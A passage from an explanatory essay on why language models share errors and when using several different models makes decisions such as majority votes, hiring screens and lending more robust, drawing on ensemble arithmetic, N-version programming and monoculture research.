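The metaphors are more direct evidence that models agree. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one in which time is a river and one in which it is a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original study's answers by their content, 90 per cent contained a river and only 3 per cent contained anything to do with weaving. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80 per cent contained a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so other topics should show less agreement.

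We can't tell whether the models agree too much without comparable human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and might do so as often as the models if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Possible causes

Most researchers suspect that models make the same mistakes because they share training data. Song and colleagues, Spiro, and Jiang and colleagues all propose this explanation, but none of them tested it. There is reasonable indirect evidence for it. Nearly all pairs of models on the leaderboards share errors, including pairs with different developers and architectures, so the cause is probably something that almost all models have in common. *Great Models Think Alike* tentatively reports that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be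 enough to avoid shared errors.

Spiro adds that the models may have absorbed human errors from text. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. But this correlation is based on only five subject areas and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Common misconceptions in the training text could also be what makes some wrong answers on a test tempting. In that case, shared data would contribute to question difficulty, and subtracting difficulty would remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

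*Preference training* may strengthen agreement that already exists. Developers use it to adjust a trained model so that it produces more of the answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. This can concentrate the model's probability on a single answer. Suppose two models each choose wrong option C 60 per cent of the time and wrong option D 40 per cent of the time. They match on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of attempts. If training makes both always choose C, they match every time, even though C was already the most common answer for both.

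One of Ding's results fits this. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave its most frequent answer to a question in 89 per cent of attempts, compared with 82 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right slightly less often (48 compared with 52 per cent). Ding did not compare the models before and after preference training, so the cause is unknown. In *Great Models Think Alike*, the link between accuracy and similar errors was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. But if such training makes models more confident, it also raises κ<sub>p</sub> directly, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

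Flawed answer keys can make correct answers look like shared errors. If the key gives B and the right answer is D, every model that answers D appears to make the same mistake. This affects strong models most. For example, a test might have 1,000 four-option questions, 20 of them with a wrong key, and the models' real errors might be independent and random. Two models that know 60 per cent of the answers would then give the same "wrong" answer in about 35 per cent of their shared failures, close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. For two models that know 97 per cent, the figure would be about 93 per cent, because nearly all their shared failures would be on questions with a wrong key. Flawed keys could therefore make models appear to converge on the same mistakes as they improve.

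Given the figure of 35 per cent, errors in the answer keys cannot explain most of the agreement among weaker models. They explained very little in one test that was checked for them. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests language models on Dutch puzzles in which a single word has to fit three clues. It reviewed 532 answers that were wrong according to the key and had come up at least six times, and found that only three should have counted as correct. Keys for difficult science questions may be less reliable, since checking them requires an expert, so the error rate has to be measured for each test.

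## When does a diversity of models make decisions more robust?

Using different models can make a decision more accurate when the models vote on it, as when a hospital asks three models whether a scan shows a tumour and follows the majority. When many organisations use models to decide separately about the same people, as when ten employers screen the same applicants, diversity mainly changes who suffers from the mistakes. Diversity has less effect in both settings if the models make the same mistakes, as even models from different developers often do.

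### Several models, one decision

Suppose that three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three models are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If three identical models are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority vote is also right 80 per cent of the time, because they always vote the same way. Independent votes help only if the models do better than chance. If three independent models are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 35 per cent of the time.

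Most real groups of models lie between these extremes. To measure where, suppose that *N* models each estimate a number, that every model's error has variance σ², and that any two models' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error adds up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances:

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*σ²] / *N*² = σ² · [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*.

The average of *M* independent models has an error variance of σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the *effective number* of independent models:

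*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

Ten models with a correlation of *r* = 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.5 here.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
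| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes. Here are two hypothetical groups of three models that answer 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Outcome | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| all three right | 64 | 72 |
| exactly one wrong | 24 | 0 |
| exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| all three wrong | 12 | 4 |
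| majority right | 88 | 72 |

If the errors are spread evenly, every model in both trios is wrong on 20 questions, and every pair is wrong together on 12. The error correlation is therefore 0.5 in both trios, and the effective number is 1.5. But voting raises accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent in the first trio and lowers it to 72 per cent in the second. Anyone planning to use a panel of models should test the accuracy of its vote as well as the correlation between its members' errors.

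The effective number also does not reflect errors that all models make in the same direction. The three forecasting models that Spiro studied all overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write *N* programs to the same specification, and a voting program compares their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the method to 1978. Writing every program several times was expensive, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun experimenting with the method again.

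The reliability expected from multi-version programming depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this by having 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

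Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests, eight failed.

We can use these counts to estimate how well voting would have worked. Averaged over all possible trios of programs, at least two of the three fail on about 37 tests in a million. A single program fails on about 702, so voting reduces failures by a factor of 19. If the programs failed independently, at least two of three would fail on only about 1 test in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

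About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain all of them. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which is also how Jo and colleagues explain much of the agreement between language models.

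The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper claims that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails.

### Copies of one model and mixtures of several

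*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one language model with mixtures of different ones. Copies can disagree because the program that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random. The researchers used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a test of common misconceptions, in which each question offered one true and one false answer. Some experiments included agents instructed to bet against the truth, but the results below come from agents that answered honestly.

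| Pair of agents | Error correlation | Effective number out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| two copies of Mistral | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| two copies of GLM-4 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| two copies of Qwen2.5 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| two copies of Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| average for copies | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| two different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

If the errors behave as the formula assumes, replacing copies with different models reduces the variance of the group's average error from 71 to 46 per cent of a single agent's. Ten different models still reduce the variance only slightly more than two independent ones would. The effective number of 2.2 assumes that each of the ten agents uses a different model. It falls to about 2.0 if the ten agents share four models, and to about 1.8 if there are five copies each of two models.

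Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama 3.1 trade in a prediction market. Each agent could buy shares in an answer, which raised that answer's price, and the final price served as the group's estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent of the time, while a single agent outside the market was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Adding copies therefore brought no detectable benefit. The researchers conclude that a market of ten copies does worse than one agent, but the difference is within the margin of error.

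The models were small, and the researchers acknowledge that a test built around misconceptions may raise the correlations. Both copies and mixtures might do better on questions without such tempting wrong answers.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between two models can show that something is wrong, even though two models can't form a majority. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs gave different results.

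The same can work for language models. Models A and B from the earlier example each answered 90 of 100 questions correctly. They gave the same answer to 88 questions, 85 of them correctly. If a person correctly answers the 12 questions on which they disagreed, 3 errors remain instead of 10. Two equally accurate models with independent, random errors would leave about 0.3 errors, but the person would have to check about 19 questions. With two identical models, all 10 errors would remain because the person would have no disagreements to check.

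Shared errors are also a problem when one model marks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* took the most accurate model from each of several developers and used its answers to mark those of other models. These judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The overestimate was often especially large for models from the judge's own developer.

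### Many organisations, the same people

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the probability is 10 per cent. The table shows the average results when 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten.

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
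|---|---|---|
| wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| people with at least one wrongful rejection | 651 | 100 |
| people whom every employer rejects | practically 0 | 100 |

Using different models leaves the number of wrongful rejections the same as using a shared one, but spreads them over more people, most of whom still get offers elsewhere. It also gives people more chances to benefit from a mistake. If ten lenders each wrongly approve 10 per cent of applicants who can't repay, an applicant who can't repay will get at least one loan 65 per cent of the time if the lenders decide independently, but only 10 per cent if they share a model.

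Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it *outcome homogenization* when the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Their measure divides the share of people who fail everywhere by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

*H* = P(all *k* decisions fail) / (*e*<sub>1</sub> · *e*<sub>2</sub> · … · *e*<sub>k</sub>),

where *e*<sub>i</sub> is the failure rate of decision-maker *i*. For models A and B, *H* is 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 5. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that many people suffer. If two employers share a model with a 10 per cent error rate, *H* is 10. If the model improves to 1 per cent, *H* rises to 100, although only a tenth as many people are shut out.

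Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared data causes homogenization by training simple models on German credit records and on US census data. The models predicted different things about each person, such as employment and health insurance. When they trained on the same people's records, they generally failed the same individuals more often than when each trained on its own sample, although accuracy was nearly identical in both cases. An audit that checked only accuracy would have missed this, as would one that compared only racial groups, because failures in the census data were concentrated on particular individuals much more than on groups.

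Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on CLIP, a large pretrained model, had less homogeneous failures than classifiers trained from scratch on a smaller collection of images. The researchers suspect that CLIP's broad training kept the classifiers built on it from learning the smaller collection's quirks. Training only a new output layer for the base model made failures more homogeneous than adjusting the whole model did. These experiments used older and simpler systems than today's language models, so they give little indication of how strong the effect would be in current hiring software.

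The conditions for homogenization already exist. Bommasani and colleagues report that 700 companies used hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue, in 2021. They also note that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, raised the same concern about finance in 2022. In finance, a change in conditions can also make a shared method fail for all its users at once. Citron and Pasquale, quoted in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), argue that this happened when the economy changed after lenders' credit assessments had converged.

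*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated such a labour market with 60 real résumés and 20 language models. Every firm offered the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 per cent would get none.

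A mixture of language models gave applicants far more chances of an interview than a single model did, though fewer than independent decisions would. The exclusion rate alone doesn't show how many people were treated unfairly, because some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job. Twenty perfect judges would also agree with one another and leave 75 per cent of applicants without an interview.

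### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

So far, the shared model has been as accurate as the alternatives. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, a shared ranking can do harm even if it is more accurate than the firms' own rankings. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a vendor's ranking, which is the same for both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

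Suppose one of three candidates is good and the other two are of no use to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The vendor's ranking puts that candidate first 65 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 15 per cent. Both rankings order the other two at random.

If both firms use the vendor's ranking, they hire the top two people on one list. One of them therefore gets the good candidate with a probability of 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85. If both use their own rankings, the first firm gets her with a probability of 0.60. If it doesn't, it hires one of the weak candidates. She is then at the top of the second firm's list if that list had her first, or if it had her second behind the person who has just been hired. The probability of this is 0.60 + 0.20/2 = 0.70, so one of the firms gets her with a probability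 of

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88.

So two less accurate rankings do better than one more accurate ranking used twice, because the second firm gets a separate assessment of the candidates. But neither firm has a reason to keep its own ranking. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over both orders of hiring.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's |
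|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.0% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the vendor's ranking whatever its rival does, but if both use it, each ends up with 42.5 per cent instead of 44.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any accuracy of the private rankings, some more accurate shared ranking has this effect if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not in all. In one common model, sharing makes no difference. In another example, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one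 of its own.

The losses in their examples are small. In one, hiring is about 4 per cent worse than with private rankings. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that for any number of firms and rankings, when firms choose rankings selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best choice of rankings would achieve. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A ranking that is systematically biased against some good candidates can violate the second assumption, and the loss can then be larger. Even when both assumptions hold, the proof allows a loss of up to half, so the small losses in the examples are better evidence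 that the effect is usually modest.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

If employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, changing the model can change who is left without a job, but not how many people are. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study a market in which every firm would prefer the same applicants but can only estimate how good each one is. Each firm makes offers to all applicants whose estimates are above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills all the jobs.

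With one shared model, an applicant gets offers from every firm or from none, so everyone who gets offers can take the job they like best. With independent evaluations, an applicant needs only one estimate above the cutoff to get a job, so successful applicants tend to have fewer offers and end up in jobs they like less. In this sense, monoculture is better for applicants on average.

Independent evaluations work better for firms than a single shared one, because an applicant's highest score among many is informative. Suppose that a strong applicant's true value is 10 and a weaker one's is 8, and that each estimate is off by a uniformly random amount between −3 and 3. In a single comparison, the weaker applicant scores higher 22 per cent of the time. If 25 firms evaluate both independently, the weaker applicant's highest score still can't exceed 11, so the strong applicant's highest score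 can be lower only if they score below 11 at all 25 firms. The probability of that is (4/6)²⁵, or about one in 25,000.

Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, firms that evaluate applicants independently select almost exactly the best ones, provided very large errors are rare enough. If such errors are more common, an applicant's highest score may just be luck. When all firms share one evaluation (monoculture), a strong applicant has a better chance of getting a favourite job but also a higher risk of getting none.

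Independent evaluations also benefit people who can apply more often. In the simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when firms ranked people at random, applicants who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same language model.

The simulation supported most of the theory. Firms got the worst results of all the arrangements with language models when they all used a single model, but the applicants who were hired got jobs they ranked higher. But firms did best when they used the newest model from each of five developers. These models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. The simulation measured applicants' quality using the researchers' own ratings of only 30 résumés, so this ordering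 might change with other jobs or other raters.

### Making models fail differently

The easiest way to reduce correlation between copies of a model is to make their answers more random. Begin and colleagues did this by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model more likely to choose less probable tokens.

| Temperature | Error correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 71.2% |
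| 0.7 | 0.65 | 69.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 61.9% |

Lower correlation between models' errors doesn't always make the group more accurate. Suppose that ten identical models all have the same error, with a variance of 1. Adding independent random noise, also with a variance of 1, to each model's estimate lowers the error correlation from 1 to 0.5 and raises the effective number of independent models from 1 to 1.8. But the variance of the average error rises from 1 to 1.1, because the shared error remains and averaging removes only part of the noise. The effective number compares the error variance of the group's average with that of its own members, so it can rise just because the members have become worse.

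Giving copies of a model different instructions seems more promising. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. This is almost as low as the correlation between different models. The study tested only one small model on one kind of question, so it isn't clear how well the method would work elsewhere.

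Changing how developers train models might do more to increase diversity. The researchers compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model, before and after preference training. The training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter one. This supports, much more directly than earlier comparisons did, the claim that preference training makes a model's answers more uniform. But the researchers compared copies of the same model, so the result doesn't show that preference training makes different developers' models agree. The training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent, so skipping it to gain diversity would make the model considerably less accurate.

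In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how much diversity one can get from a single dataset. They study the probability that all *k* models trained on it are wrong about the same person, which depends on why the models fail.

Some errors come from chance elements in training, such as the random seed. Runs that differ only in their seed can disagree on many individual cases, which is the Rashomon effect, and training several times then gives a person several chances. Suppose that a single run is wrong about someone with probability *q*, and that changing the training sample while keeping the seed changes the verdict with a probability of at most ρ. For most samples, the probability that all *k* runs fail is then at most

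(2*q* + √ρ)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.3<sup>*k*</sup>, or 2.7 per cent for three runs. It holds for at least 90 per cent of training samples.

Other errors come from gaps in the training data, which retraining with new seeds can't fill. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people with unusual careers. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from this group. Every model trained on that sample may then reject such people, however many models there are. Reducing the chance of a gap to 1 per cent requires a sample of about 4,600 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid needing more data.

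If developers can't get more data, they can split what they have and train each model on a different part. Each model is then usually less accurate, but the models are less likely to fail together. Cohen and colleagues conclude that this can be worthwhile when a joint failure would be especially harmful. Their results are mathematical and concern yes-or-no classification. Companies that train language models on much the same web pages would have to give up a large part of their data to apply the idea, so it is more practical for small models built for one purpose.

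A panel's designer can also add a member meant to differ from the others. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents propose portfolios, then review and vote on them. One agent looks for the portfolio that differs most from the average of the others, among those whose expected return relative to risk is at least 75 per cent of the best available. The researchers, who have founded companies in this field, present the published example as a single run and not as a test of past performance, so it isn't evidence that the extra agent improves decisions.

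### What diversity costs

A diverse panel may need weaker members. Suppose that one model is right 90 per cent of the time and that two others, each with accuracy *q*, make independent errors. The majority of the three is right with a probability of

0.9 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²) + 0.1 × *q*².

When a model with 90 per cent accuracy joins two less accurate models in a majority vote, and their errors are independent, the panel is also 90 per cent accurate if the other two are each 75 per cent accurate. If they are each 80 per cent accurate, the panel's accuracy rises to 92.8 per cent, and if they are each 70 per cent accurate, it falls to 86.8 per cent. Real models' errors are correlated, so the additional members usually have to be better than this calculation suggests. Giving the best model more votes can reduce the loss of accuracy from weaker members, but its vote may then decide every case.

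Diversity can also cause equal cases to be treated differently. If an office assigned each case at random to model A or model B, the answer would depend on the assignment in 12 cases out of 100. Two people with identical applications could get different decisions, and no one could explain to them why. An office can avoid this by having both models assess every case, at twice the cost. Separate employers would have to coordinate their decisions, which would remove the diversity that gives a rejected applicant another chance.

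Finally, models with different conceptual structures may apply the same rule differently. Suppose an official protects the penguin and tells two models to treat similar animals alike. A model that sorts animals by habitat would also protect the dolphin and the sea turtle, while one that sorts them by ancestry would also protect the ostrich. It is easy to count the models' votes on a single animal but hard to combine their reasons and categories. Nakashima and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when models given the same list of software faults assigned many items to different categories.

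Such differences can also be useful, because they may reveal that the rule is ambiguous. But different concepts don't guarantee different errors, as the habitat and ancestry models show. Tieman and Markou also found only a weak link between differences in models' writing and their shared failures. Anyone choosing models for a panel therefore has to compare the models' errors on the kind of case the panel will decide.
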